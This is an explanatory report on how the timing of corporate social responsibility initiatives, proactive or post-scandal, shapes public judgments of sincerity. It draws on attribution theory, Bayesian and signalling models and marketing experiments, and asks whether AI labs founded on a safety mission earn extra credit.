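# Proactive and reactive corporate social responsibility: how timing shapes judgments of sincerity, and whether safety-founded AI labs get extra credit

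## What proactive and reactive responsibility mean, and why people judge motives

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does, or says it does, for society beyond what law and profit require. It includes charitable giving, support for a cause, the treatment of employees, pollution control, working conditions in foreign factories and product safety. *Doing Better at Doing Good* (Bhattacharya and Sen, 2004) reported that more than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, addressed CSR on their websites. Many of those companies hoped to profit from it. In a 2002 poll, 84% of Americans said they would be likely to switch to a brand associated with a good cause if price and quality were similar.

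Answers like that overstate how readily people give credit. In Bhattacharya and Sen's own focus groups and surveys, consumers wondered why a company had taken up a cause and were generally wary of its sincerity. One respondent dismissed corporate support for causes as "just a tax write-off". Timing is one of the clues people use to decide whether such suspicion is fair, and researchers in marketing and management usually describe it as "proactive" or "reactive".

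### One pair of words, two meanings

In the more common usage, a company's initiative is proactive if it begins before any report of the company's own wrongdoing, and reactive if it begins after the public has linked the company to a harm. Becker-Olsen and Hill (2005), in *The Impact of Perceived Corporate Social Responsibility On Consumer Behavior*, give an example of each. Home Depot, a hardware chain, supports Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, and no scandal prompted that support. Exxon took up environmental causes after a major oil spill. (Later researchers usually cite the 2006 journal version of this working paper, which has B. A. Cudmore as a third author.) Groza, Pronschinske and Walker (2011), in *Perceived Organizational Motives and Consumer Responses to Proactive and Reactive CSR*, make the same distinction.

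An initiative is reactive in this sense when it responds to an event for which the company might be blamed. Companies also respond to hurricanes and earthquakes, and Becker-Olsen and Hill cite earlier work in which consumers liked help after a natural disaster better than support for an ongoing cause. Because people don't blame companies for natural disasters, Becker-Olsen and Hill built their own experiment on timing around events for which a firm might be culpable.

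Other researchers use the same two words for the order in which people hear things. In their 2009 work on corporate hypocrisy, Wagner and colleagues called a company's communication proactive when its statement about responsibility came before the conduct that contradicted it, and reactive when the statement came afterwards. Suppose a clothing company promises that no child works for its suppliers, and a newspaper then finds children in one of the factories. The promise is proactive in this sense, but it would be reactive if it came after the newspaper story.

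The two usages yield opposite results. In studies that place an initiative before or after a scandal, people think better of the company that moved early. Wagner and colleagues found that the early statement made people see more hypocrisy. These findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. In the experiments on initiatives, only the proactive company had a clean record. In the hypocrisy research, the company broke its word regardless of which news people saw first. So an early promise can help a company as long as nothing contradicts it, but hurt the company once something does.

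The shared vocabulary has misled even specialists. Groza and colleagues cite Wagner's study alongside Becker-Olsen's as evidence that proactive CSR produces more favourable attitudes, although Wagner's main comparison concerned something else and had the opposite result. To avoid this confusion, this report uses "proactive" and "reactive" only for whether an initiative began before or after the public linked the company to a harm. It uses "statement-first" and "conduct-first" for the order in which people learn of a promise and of conduct that contradicts it.

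### How people reason from an act to a motive

Timing matters because observers cannot see motives and have to infer them. Attribution theory is the part of social psychology that deals with such inferences. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, explain its central idea with a balloon. A balloon that rises in still air probably contains helium, but one that rises on a windy day may or may not, since the wind could have lifted it anyway. According to the theory, observers judge other people in much the same way. They subtract what the situation would have produced from the behaviour and attribute the rest to the person's character or beliefs.

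Edward Jones and Keith Davis first stated this reasoning formally in 1965. Harold Kelley extended it in 1967 into the discounting principle, or discounting, under which an observer should give less weight to one explanation of an act when another explanation would be sufficient. Exxon's need to repair its reputation would explain its environmental spending after the spill even if nobody at the company cared about the sea. Somebody there may well have cared, but the spending is not good evidence of it. Home Depot faced no such pressure, so an observer has more reason to think it acted from conviction. That reason is not conclusive, because the hope of extra sales could also explain almost anything a company does in public.

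People ought to discount in this way, but they do it imperfectly. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro. They told some students that the writer had chosen a side freely and others that a debate coach had assigned it. Students who knew the side was assigned still concluded that the writer leaned towards the view in the essay, though much less strongly than the others did. Gilbert and Malone call this habit correspondence bias and note that scores of experiments have reproduced it. If people judge companies the same way, they will give a company a little credit even for an initiative that a scandal forced on it, and somewhat too much credit for a noble promise that was also good for business.

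Unlike the students in Jones and Harris's experiment, companies generally want their audience to think well of them, and the audience knows it. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, built a theory on this knowledge. People gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and they draw on what they have learned to cope with each new attempt. This can change their opinion of both the product and the marketer. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to gain from them. They judge that the original article has become more important since it was published.

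In CSR, the two theories fit together roughly as follows. A person reads about a good deed and forms a mildly favourable view. If something about the deed raises a question, the person thinks harder, remembers what companies usually want, and views the deed less favourably. Becker-Olsen and Hill expected reactive initiatives to prompt this rethinking more often, because the preceding harm suggests an obvious motive. The motive for a proactive initiative is ambiguous, and many people will not bother to question it.

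### Which motives people accept and which they resent

Early marketing studies tended to classify motives as either self-serving or public-serving. In 2006, Pam Ellen, Deborah Webb and Lois Mohr divided them more finely, and three of their categories recur in later research on timing. Groza and colleagues adapted the 2006 questionnaire, which asks people how much they agree with statements about why a company acted.

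| Motive | What the observer believes | Sample statement | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values-driven | The company believes in the cause | "Their owners and employees believe in this cause" | Approval |
| Strategic | The company wants to win or keep business | "They will get more customers by supporting this initiative" | Acceptance |
| Stakeholder-driven | The company acts because others demand it | "They feel their customers expect it" | Resentment |

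Ellen, Webb and Mohr found that people were more willing to buy from a company when they saw its motives as values-driven or strategic, and less willing when they saw them as stakeholder-driven. Groza and colleagues' explanation is that consumers take it for granted that a firm has to attract business, but see an initiative it adopts only under pressure as forced and therefore insincere. "It's a two-way street," said a participant in one of Bhattacharya and Sen's focus groups, expressing the same tolerance of strategic motives.

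This tolerance has limits. In an experiment by Becker-Olsen and Hill, some participants read that a company hoped its charitable programme would boost sales, and others that it hoped to help people at risk. Those who read the openly commercial version had less favourable attitudes and weaker intentions to buy, but they did not find the company less credible. Becker-Olsen and Hill connect this result with Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier's 2003 argument that scepticism comes less from the pursuit of profit than from a gap between the aims a company states and the aims its actions suggest. On that view, a firm that admits to mixed motives is liked somewhat less but keeps people's trust. A firm that claims to act purely for the good of others is more exposed to scepticism, because any sign of commercial calculation counts against the claim.

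### AI developers with a founding mission

All of this concerns initiatives that an existing business adds to its ordinary work, but some companies start out with a social purpose. One consumer in Bhattacharya and Sen's research said it made a difference whether responsibility belonged to a company's "founding principles" or was "a sort of add-on after the fact". Participants named Patagonia, which makes outdoor clothing, and Tom's of Maine, which makes toothpaste, as pioneers. A single remark is weak evidence, but it fits the logic of discounting, since a founding purpose cannot be a response to the company's own scandals. It also suggests that such companies might get more credit than any others.

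Several artificial intelligence (AI) developers have a claim to that kind of credit. Here, "mission-founded lab" means an AI developer whose founders gave safety or broad benefit as a reason for creating it.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company funded by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other entrepreneurs, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Its launch statement, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), set the goals of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return, and of distributing AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely".

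Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its leaders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI partly over differences about safety (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*). When it announced its first $124 million of investment in May 2021, Anthropic (2021) called itself an AI safety and research company and said it would develop large-scale systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust".

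In June 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who had signed OpenAI's launch statement, started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company's only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

OpenAI's presence on this list affects how to read almost any evidence on the subject. Like Anthropic, it had a safety mission from the start, so merely having one cannot explain a difference in public trust between the two companies. The difference could come from what each mission emphasizes, or from later conduct, products, executives' public remarks or familiarity. It would be fairer to compare either lab with a company such as Meta or Microsoft, which came to AI from other businesses, though the companies would still differ in age, size and much else.

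The question is whether a lab's founding mission leads people to judge its ambiguous acts more favourably than they would judge the same acts by another company. AI developers do many things that can be read either way. A lab that delays a model for safety reasons may be cautious or may be advertising the model's power, and one that asks for regulation may fear the technology or want to burden its rivals.

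Research on CSR gives no single obvious answer about whether safety-founded AI labs get extra credit, because a founding mission is early in both of the senses that the literature confuses. It precedes any scandal of the lab's own, which should help. People may also hear the lab's promise before they hear of conduct that contradicts it, which should make the contradiction look worse. Safety also has commercial value, so people can suspect a strategic motive. Gioino writes that Anthropic's safety-first positioning has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors' models.

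Gioino also argues that Anthropic's warnings about catastrophic risk persuaded engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who would arguably have trusted its motives anyway, while leaving a general audience with the impression that the whole industry was dangerous. She supports this with the history of airline advertising, not with data on who trusts Anthropic, so it remains a conjecture. If she is right, people who admire a mission-founded lab may have been inclined to trust it already, and its mission may have earned it little goodwill from anyone else.

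## How an observer infers sincerity from timing

Suppose two supermarket chains start paying for independent inspections of the farms that supply them. One starts in an ordinary year, and the other starts a month after newspapers report forced labour at one of its suppliers. The programmes are identical, so a shopper who wants to know which chain's managers care about farm workers can judge only by when each programme began.

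### Reasons for an act and reasons against it

Discounting weakens the case that the second chain's managers were sincere, because bad publicity could have produced the inspections whether or not they cared. Both explanations could still be true. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010) give a similar example in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*. Someone who sees a wet lawn becomes less sure that their new sprinkler worked after learning that it rained overnight, although rain does not stop sprinklers from working.

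Harold Kelley paired this with an augmentation principle, under which an observer infers a stronger motive when people do something despite expense, risk or sacrifice. In *The processes of causal attribution*, Kelley (1973) brought both principles together with the rest of his work on how people explain events. Klein (2011) found that people make a similar inference about means, judging a method especially useful for the goal it serves if it damages someone's other goals. In the supermarket case, the shopper has more reason to believe the first chain is sincere if the inspections pushed its prices above its rivals' when no customer was asking for inspections.

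*No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021), a review of research on how good deeds backfire, reports that people think better of help that requires a sacrifice from the helper, and that their opinion of a donor depends more on the donor's sacrifice than on the good the donation does. People also praise gifts of time more than gifts of money, even though they admit that giving time is often less efficient. The review also cites evidence that when a company with a bad reputation takes up a good cause, consumers tend to suspect it of trying to whitewash that reputation.

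An early initiative avoids the discounting that a scandal brings, but it earns augmentation only if the company gives something up for it, and acting early can require little sacrifice.

### How much discounting is justified

Psychologists argued for decades about whether people discount too little or too much, partly because they had no clear standard for the right amount. In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick proposed one by writing people's causal assumptions as probabilities and working out what followed. They found that discounting is rational under most sets of assumptions but not all, and that the right amount varies. They also ran two studies that measured both people's assumptions and their conclusions. Some judgments that earlier researchers had called biased followed sensibly from the assumptions of the people who made them.

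*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes an experiment that revised the Castro essay study. Participants read an essay in favour of Castro. They knew there was a 50% chance that the writer had chosen a side freely, and that otherwise the writer had been assigned one of the two sides with equal probability. If free writers always write what they believe, a Castro supporter would produce such an essay with probability 0.75 and an opponent with probability 0.25, so the essay is fairly good evidence that the writer supports Castro. Once readers learn that the writer was following instructions, the essay is no longer evidence of the writer's view, because supporters and opponents were then equally likely to write it. Participants' belief that the writer favoured Castro dropped significantly when they learned this.

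Khemlani and Oppenheimer list four things that determine how much discounting is rational in Morris and Larrick's analysis, and all of them matter when the actor is a company:

- **Prior probability.** An observer has to start from some view of how common sincerity is among companies of this kind.
- **Sufficiency.** If most companies sit out a scandal without changing anything, bad publicity is a weak explanation, and a company that does change deserves some credit.
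- **Independence.** Scandals may be less common at sincere companies, in which case the scandal is itself evidence about the company.
- **The number of other causes.** A new law, a demand from a large investor or a rival's programme could also explain the initiative.

Ambuehl and colleagues give the exact condition under which discounting is rational when the two causes are independent. The first cause must multiply the probability of the act by a smaller factor when the second cause is present than when it is absent. For companies, this means sincerity must raise the probability that a firm acts by a smaller factor after a scandal than before one. This is usually plausible, because nearly every firm does something after a scandal.

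The condition fails when an act needs both causes. Suppose managers have wanted an expensive reform for years, but the board refuses to pay for it until a scandal frightens the directors. If the reform required both the managers' concern and the board's fear, news of the scandal gives no reason to doubt that the managers' concern was sincere.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines these considerations in one calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a firm is sincere before the observer learns anything about its conduct. Let *a* be the probability that a sincere firm would act as this one did, and *b* the probability that an opportunistic firm would. The chance that the firm is sincere, given what it did, is then

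*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

In this example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 firms are sincere, so *p* is 0.30. Sincere firms adopt a responsibility initiative early with probability 0.6 and opportunistic firms with probability 0.2. Among firms that did not adopt early, sincere ones adopt after a scandal with probability 0.95 and opportunistic ones with probability 0.90.

| What the observer knows about the firm | Sincere firms | Opportunistic firms | Chance of sincerity |
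|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| It adopted early | 180 | 140 | 0.56 |
| It did not adopt early | 120 | 560 | 0.18 |
| It adopted only after a scandal, and scandals strike both kinds of firm equally often | 114 | 504 | 0.18 |
| It adopted only after a scandal, and scandals strike 10% of sincere firms and 30% of opportunistic ones | 11.4 | 151.2 | 0.07 |

(For simplicity, the fourth row supposes that a scandal strikes every firm that did not adopt early.)

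Early adoption raises the chance that a firm is sincere from 0.30 to 0.56. Letting the early opportunity pass lowers it from 0.30 to 0.176, and adopting after the scandal then raises it slightly, to 0.184. For a firm that had no earlier opportunity, perhaps because it was too new, the same post-scandal initiative would raise the chance from 0.30 to 0.31.

So a sufficient second cause can cancel the credit for a good deed, but it cannot by itself make the observer think worse of the firm than before. That takes further evidence, which in this example is the firm's earlier inaction and the scandal. Khemlani and Oppenheimer note that some psychologists call a return to the observer's starting belief "explaining away" and reserve "discounting" for a fall below it, although writers often use the terms interchangeably.

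The last row of the table shows the effect of the scandal. If careful, well-meaning firms get into trouble less often, then a scandal counts against a firm, and the chance that a late adopter is sincere drops from 0.18 to 0.07. This drop is unrelated to when the initiative began, and a scandal would also lower the chance for an early adopter, from 0.56 to 0.30. If the observer knows that an early adopter has had no scandal, the chance rises to 0.62. The gap between 0.62 for an early adopter without a scandal and 0.07 for a late adopter with one therefore combines the effects of timing and scandal, and an experiment that compares only those two firms can't separate them.

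### When an early claim is easy to make

Opportunistic firms are more likely to claim responsibility early if doing so already attracts staff, capital or customers. If they do so with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, then of the 1,000 firms, 180 sincere ones still make the claim, but so do 350 opportunistic ones. The chance that an early claimant is sincere is then 0.34, only slightly above the observer's initial 0.30.

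The claim is just as early as before, but the ratio of *a* to *b* has fallen from 3 to 1.2. If sincere and opportunistic firms were equally likely to make the claim, an observer would learn nothing from its date about whether a firm is sincere.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains what keeps such a ratio high. It considers employers who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be but can see how much education the applicant has. In its example, Group I workers are worth 1 to an employer and Group II workers are worth 2, and education does not raise anyone's output. To get a given amount of education, *y*, a Group I worker must spend *y* in money, time and effort, while a Group II worker spends only half as much.

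Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A Group I worker who studied that much would have 0.5 left after the cost, so they do better to skip it and take 1. A Group II worker would have 1.25 left, so they do better to study. Education then separates the two groups, and the employers' belief that educated workers are more productive is correct. The same happens for any threshold between 1 and 2. But if the threshold is only 0.5, both groups gain by studying, and employers can't use education to tell them apart.

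A signal therefore has to be easier to send for those who have the quality than for those who lack it. Spence points out that if it were equally hard for everyone, no matter how hard, everyone would invest in it in the same way and employers could not use it to tell applicants apart.

The argument applies to companies with a small change. A sincere firm values the good an initiative does as well as any profit it brings. Say an inspection programme costs $10 million and brings in $4 million of extra business, and the owners of a sincere firm would give up $8 million for the sake of the farm workers. The programme is worth $12 million to them, so they go ahead. An opportunistic firm would lose $6 million, so it does not go ahead. If the extra business rises to $11 million, both firms go ahead, and an observer can no longer use the programme to tell them apart.

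This also explains why discounting and augmentation make sense. After a scandal, an initiative also helps repair the firm's reputation, which raises its commercial return and attracts firms that do not care about the cause. A sacrifice is a cost that the commercial return does not cover, so it keeps those firms out. Acting early is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that it is less profitable than acting late, which is true for some causes, but for others the first firm to act earns the most.

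Safety claims by AI developers may or may not be evidence of sincerity, depending on whether an insincere lab would also gain from making them. Gioino reports that Anthropic's safety-first positioning reassured corporate buyers, a commercial benefit that OpenAI or any other lab selling to cautious customers could also seek. Each act also has to be judged separately. A statement of values takes little time to write, so an insincere lab can publish one as easily as a sincere lab can. Turning down a profitable contract or holding back a finished product is harder to imitate, unless the publicity is worth more than the lost sales.

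Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. A company, however, makes claims to the same public for years, so a firm that expects to break its promise may also have a reputation to lose if people find out.

### Where real observers depart from the calculation

People tend to adjust their beliefs in the right direction but by too little. *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (2013) argues that people who reason about several causes reach approximately Bayesian judgments. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude from their survey, however, that discounting occurs often but not always, and is typically weaker than the Bayesian benchmark. An observer who adjusts too little would give the late firm in the worked example more than 0.07 and the early firm less than 0.56.

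Experience seems to help. Ambuehl and colleagues report that people fail to discount more often when they read a description of the probabilities than when they learn them case by case. But learning case by case requires feedback, and the public gets little of it. Employers in Spence's model eventually find out how productive each worker is and correct their beliefs, whereas shoppers almost never find out why a company acted. If shoppers underestimate how often opportunistic firms make early promises, they may never correct the mistake.

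Observers may not discount one cause just because they know of another possible cause. In the first of three experiments in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Fischhoff and Shaklee, 1977), the presence of another possible cause did not change how likely people thought it was that the first cause had played a part. Their estimate fell only when they learned that the other cause had definitely contributed. If this holds for companies, a news report that a firm acted "under pressure from" its critics should hurt its perceived sincerity more than a report that mentions the criticism and the initiative without saying that one led to the other.

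The worked example also sorts firms into two kinds, but observers often see mixed motives. *Virtue Discounting*, a paper on why good deeds done in public earn less credit, found a correlation of only −0.46 between ratings of principled motives and ratings of reputation-seeking motives. Many people evidently think an actor can have both. Rating scales can hide this if they put the person at one end and the situation at the other, because any increase in one explanation then automatically reduces the other. Khemlani and Oppenheimer cite a 1998 critique by John McClure, who objected to such scales and observed that many discounting effects disappeared when researchers asked about the two explanations separately.

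In 1993 James Hilton, Steven Fein and Dale Miller reported that observers who suspected an ulterior motive thought more actively about why a person had acted, and Fein made the same point in 1996. The suspicious observers in the 1993 research considered several explanations and resisted correspondence bias. But they were willing to draw strong conclusions about the person's character when they learned something that made the other explanations less plausible.

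This research concerned judgments of individuals, but it fits Becker-Olsen and Hill's expectation that people question reactive initiatives more than proactive ones. An early claim that brings in customers might then receive far more credit than the 0.34 it deserves in the worked example, at least until someone points out who profits from it. A disgraced company could regain credibility with evidence that rules out the cynical explanation, such as continuing to pay for inspections long after press coverage has ended.

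When people know that a good deed is profitable, they can judge it more harshly than a Bayesian observer would. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier experiment by George Newman and Daylian Cain with 501 Americans. Some participants read about a department-store owner who gave several million dollars to a children's hospital because the publicity would bring in shoppers. Others read that he had spent the money on advertising for the same reason. On a nine-point scale that combined liking, approval and ethics, the donor averaged 5.28, well below the advertiser's 6.76. Participants also thought the donor was more deceptive. A Bayesian observer has no reason to think that the donor cares less about sick children than the advertiser does.

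The order reversed when the story included a reminder of what the owner could have done instead. The donor scored 6.56 when participants read that he could have bought advertising, with none of the money going to charity. The advertiser fell to 5.58 when they read that he could have donated. Without the reminder, people seem to have compared the donor with someone who gives for purely unselfish reasons, and the advertiser with an ordinary businessman. The stories stated the owner's motive, so the experiment does not test how people infer motives from timing. But it suggests that people judge a company by a stricter standard when it presents a profitable policy as a moral one than when it calls the policy good business.

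## What experiments found about early and post-scandal initiatives

Much of the research on timing builds on two experiments by Becker-Olsen and Hill, who recruited unpaid adults from a continuing-education programme. In one they varied how well a cause suited the company and what the company hoped to gain, and in the other they varied whether the initiative followed a harm.

### Whether the cause suits the company

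Marketing researchers use "fit" to mean how well a cause matches a company's products, image and customers. Theory did not clearly predict its effect. A good match is easy to understand and reinforces what people already know about a company, but it might also make the commercial advantage more obvious. Some theorists expected people to prefer a slight mismatch.

Becker-Olsen and Hill wanted to vary fit without also varying how much people liked the company or cared about the cause. They asked 28 people to rate eight companies and six causes. From these they picked two companies that people liked equally, Home Depot and the cosmetics maker Revlon, and two causes that people cared about equally, homelessness and domestic violence. Home Depot has good fit with homelessness, and Revlon with domestic violence. Swapping the causes gives two pairs with poor fit.

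In the experiment, 108 adults rated one of the companies and said how likely they were to buy from it. They then read a newspaper clipping with three business stories, one of which described the company's initiative. The story said the initiative was meant either to boost sales or to help people at risk. Participants then rated the company again, so the results show how much one short story changed their opinion.

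Good fit raised opinions by an average of 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, while poor fit lowered them by 0.79. Intentions to buy rose by 0.39 with good fit and fell by 0.90 with poor fit. Participants wrote an average of 4.64 thoughts about a poorly matched initiative, compared with 2.13 about a well-matched one. Some asked why the company would do such a thing, and some suspected that it wanted to "make a quick buck".

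The company's motive made less difference. Opinions rose by 0.21 when it hoped to help people and fell by 0.34 when it hoped to sell more. Becker-Olsen and Hill write in their abstract that a profit motive made even well-matched initiatives damaging, but their own figures for attitude show that opinions of a company with a well-matched, openly commercial initiative rose by 0.21, compared with 0.57 when a well-matched initiative was meant to help people.

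A poorly chosen cause therefore hurt a popular company more than a well-chosen one helped it. The rating scale may explain some of this difference, because people in the preliminary survey gave Home Depot and Revlon more than 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

### Three companies, with and without a harm

For the timing experiment, Becker-Olsen and Hill gave 150 adults stories about Home Depot, Ford or Toys R Us, a chain of toy shops. All the initiatives had good fit. In the reactive versions, each followed something bad:

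- Home Depot laid off 1,200 employees, 20 of whom could not find other work and became homeless. The company then joined local shelters in helping homeless people find jobs.
- Fourteen children suffered severe injuries in Ford Windstar vans because their car seats were not properly installed. Ford then began a campaign on child-seat safety.
- Someone took a seven-year-old girl from a Toys R Us shop and murdered her. The company then started several programmes for missing children.

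In the proactive versions, nothing tied the company to the cause except its line of business.

Participants thought better of a company after reading a proactive version and worse of it after reading a reactive one. They also found the proactive companies more credible, were more inclined to buy from them, and thought better of their management, though not of their products. Becker-Olsen and Hill suggest that readers of the reactive stories thought managers could have prevented what happened. The 2005 working paper gives test statistics for these effects without averages, so it shows that the differences were statistically reliable but not how large they were.

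It does give averages for the thoughts that participants wrote down, which are more revealing.

| Thoughts per person | Proactive version | Reactive version |
|---|---|---|
| All thoughts | 2.36 | 4.56 |
| About the company's motive | 1.19 | 0.96 |
| Blaming the company for the problem | 0.14 | 1.56 |
| About how effective the company or programme was | 0.78 | 1.89 |

The reactive stories made people think more, as Becker-Olsen and Hill had predicted. The extra thoughts were about blame and effectiveness, although the researchers had expected them to be about motive. People wrote slightly fewer thoughts about motive after the reactive stories, but the difference was not statistically significant.

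The tone of the thoughts about motive did change. Readers of the proactive stories tended to write that the company was helping and that both it and the cause would benefit, while readers of the reactive stories called its motives selfish and profit-driven, as discounting predicts. Blame is a separate reaction, since someone can hold Ford responsible for fourteen injured children and still believe that its managers sincerely want to prevent more injuries.

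### Principled and calculating at once

Groza and colleagues asked people about motives directly. They gave 115 undergraduates an article about Mayetta Food and Beverage Corp, a company they invented so that nobody would already have an opinion of it. Half the students read that Mayetta had voluntarily donated money to remedy an environmental problem. The other half read that its initiative was part of its response to a problem it had caused. The researchers repeated the experiment with 271 other students.

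*Consumer Response to Proactive and Reactive Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Contributions* (Siddique, 2022), a master's thesis at Brock University, describes three similar experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiments used invented companies that made sports shoes, furniture and luxury fashion. The furniture and fashion experiments included questions about motive.

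The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales. The first number in each pair is for the proactive initiative and the second for the reactive one.

| Participants and company | Values-driven | Strategic | Stakeholder-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 students, food | 4.78 / 3.10 | 5.70 / 4.89 | 4.31 / 4.60 |
| 271 students, food | 5.19 / 2.91 | 5.67 / 4.69 | 4.75 / 5.08 |
| 171 online participants, furniture | 5.90 / 4.71 | 5.72 / 5.21 | 5.45 / 5.28 |
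| 189 online participants, fashion | 5.75 / 4.63 | 5.60 / 4.98 | 5.44 / 5.10 |

All four groups thought that the early company believed in its cause more than the late one did, and that it also had stronger strategic (business) motives. The students rated the early company's strategic motives even higher than its values-driven ones. They seem to have admired it as a company that cared about the environment and also expected to profit from doing so.

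Groza and colleagues had predicted this combination. They reasoned that early initiatives look strategic because a company has to plan them, whereas reactive ones respond to an unexpected event.

The wording of the questionnaire suggests another explanation. Two of its three statements about strategic motives are predictions that the company "will get more customers" through the initiative and will keep more of its existing ones. A student who has just read that Mayetta damaged the environment may doubt that a clean-up will win it customers, and so give a low strategic rating while still thinking the company just as calculating.

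The Brock experiments support this reading to some extent. Siddique also asked about egoistic motives, another category from the 2006 research by Ellen, Webb and Mohr, which covers using a cause for selfish ends. These ratings were higher for reactive initiatives than for proactive ones, at 5.37 against 4.54 for the furniture company and 5.30 against 4.67 for the fashion company. So people attributed initiatives that followed a harm less to business strategy and more to selfishness. They saw early action as calculated, but only in the way a sensible business plan is, and did not judge it worse for that.

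The ratings for stakeholder-driven motives fit the theory less well. If people resent a reactive initiative because outsiders forced it on the company, the second number in that column should be clearly higher than the first. It was significantly higher only among the 271 students, and by just a third of a point. There was no reliable difference in the first student group or the furniture group, and in the fashion group the second number was significantly lower. People may assume that customers and society expect responsibility from every company, whether or not it has done anything wrong. These experiments provide little evidence that people mark down late initiatives because they look forced.

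### How much of the effect runs through motives

Groza and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about motive explain why people preferred the early company. In the experiment with 115 students, the early company scored 2.27 points higher on attitude and 1.99 points higher on intention to buy. The researchers then used regression to estimate these gaps between students who gave the same ratings for values-driven and strategic motives. The gap in attitude fell to 1.12 and the gap in intention to buy to 1.42.

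Beliefs about motive accounted for about half of the difference in attitude and 29% of the difference in intention to buy. In the larger experiment, they accounted for about 34% and 41%. Statisticians call this partial mediation, because the rest of the difference had some other source. An obvious candidate is simple disapproval of a company that had harmed the environment.

Even these shares may be too high. The students rated the company and its motives in the same sitting, and someone who was angry with Mayetta could have given it low ratings on every question. In the regression, that anger would look like a belief about motive.

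Becker-Olsen and Hill avoided this problem by directly varying the company's stated aim. This changed ratings of the company's motive by 2.25 points but opinions of the company by only 0.55. The comparison is rough because participants already knew the companies, Home Depot and Revlon, which probably limited how much their opinions changed. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that motive affected opinions as much as the regressions imply.

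### Who tells the story

In the larger experiment, Groza and colleagues told some students that the article came from Mayetta's website and others that it came from *The New York Times* website. They also set the initiative either in the students' home state or in Malaysia.

The initiative's location made no reliable difference to how students rated the company's motives. However, Baghi and Antonetti (2026) say in *Is reactive corporate social responsibility such a bad idea?* that the experiment found people are less sceptical of local initiatives.

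The gap in values-driven ratings between the proactive and reactive initiatives was about 2.6 points when the news came from the company, Mayetta, and about 2.0 when it came from the newspaper. Almost all of this difference came from the reactive initiative, which averaged about 2.6 when Mayetta described it and 3.2 when the newspaper did. The proactive initiative scored between 5.1 and 5.3 either way.

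Groza and colleagues therefore advise companies to announce early initiatives themselves and let outsiders report those that follow a scandal. The averages support the advice about post-scandal initiatives better than the advice about early ones. A company gained almost nothing by announcing its own early initiative, and doing so made students more likely to think it was answering to stakeholders.

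### What else changes besides the date

People in all these experiments preferred the early company, and later research had similar results. In *Which corporate social responsibility (CSR) approach optimizes customer engagement behavior?*, Dahrouj, Itani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on social initiatives, another on environmental ones, and a survey. They found that "chiefly proactive" companies did more than "chiefly reactive" ones to make customers identify with a brand, love it and engage with it. The advantage was greater when a company publicised its efforts on social media.

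It is harder to say that timing caused the preference. In the experiments by Becker-Olsen and Hill, Groza and colleagues, and Siddique, the company that acted late had also laid people off or polluted the environment, or a child had been abducted from one of its shops. Those events would lower people's opinion of a company whatever it did next. Becker-Olsen and Hill briefly acknowledge that timing may be mixed up with other factors, such as locus of control (whether the cause of an event lies with the company or outside it).

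These experiments did not include a company that causes harm and does nothing about it. Opinions of Ford fell when people read about the injured children together with the safety campaign, but they might have fallen further without the campaign. The experiments therefore don't show that reactive initiatives backfire or that doing nothing would be better.

Baghi and Antonetti come closer to testing what an initiative adds. In their three experiments, every brand had been through a crisis and either responded with a responsibility initiative or only apologised. The initiative worked better than an apology when the brand was already known for responsibility. When the brand was known for performance, the initiative worked no better, although it would have cost much more. Perceived benevolence explained the difference, since people thought an initiative showed more goodwill when it came from a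 brand with a responsible image.

Their real-life example is Patagonia. Journalists reported that it shared a Sri Lankan supplier with fast-fashion brands and that the workers making its clothes had no better conditions. Patagonia's founder responded by promising to fund a day-care centre and a health and sanitation programme in the area. Going by these results, people would give Patagonia more credit for that promise than they would give a company known only for the quality of its jackets.

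Events that are nobody's fault offer another way to separate lateness from guilt. In *Charitable programs and the retailer*, Ellen, Mohr and Webb (2000) used attribution theory and research on gift-giving to predict when people would think well of a shop's charitable offers. They found that people prefer disaster relief to support for ongoing causes. A donation to hurricane victims comes after the hurricane, and that evidently doesn't count against it. Ellen and colleagues suggested that people see a response to a disaster as altruistic, but wonder what the company gets out of supporting a long-running cause.

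That comparison isn't a clean test of timing either, because a disaster is also more urgent and more moving than an ongoing cause. But its result agrees with crisis research that varies how much the company is at fault. Baghi and Antonetti cite a 2018 study by Kim and Choi in which people responded better to a reactive initiative after an accident than after deliberate wrongdoing. Rim and Ferguson's 2020 experiments on blameless and preventable crises are consistent with that finding. The initiatives were all reactive, but the companies differed in how much they were to blame.

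Siddique's furniture experiment contains a similar comparison, although he designed it for another purpose. Some participants read about environmental initiatives and others about social ones. In the reactive versions, the environmental initiatives followed news of pollution, and the social initiatives followed news that the company bought from unethical suppliers. Respondents to a preliminary survey had rated the two scandals equally serious.

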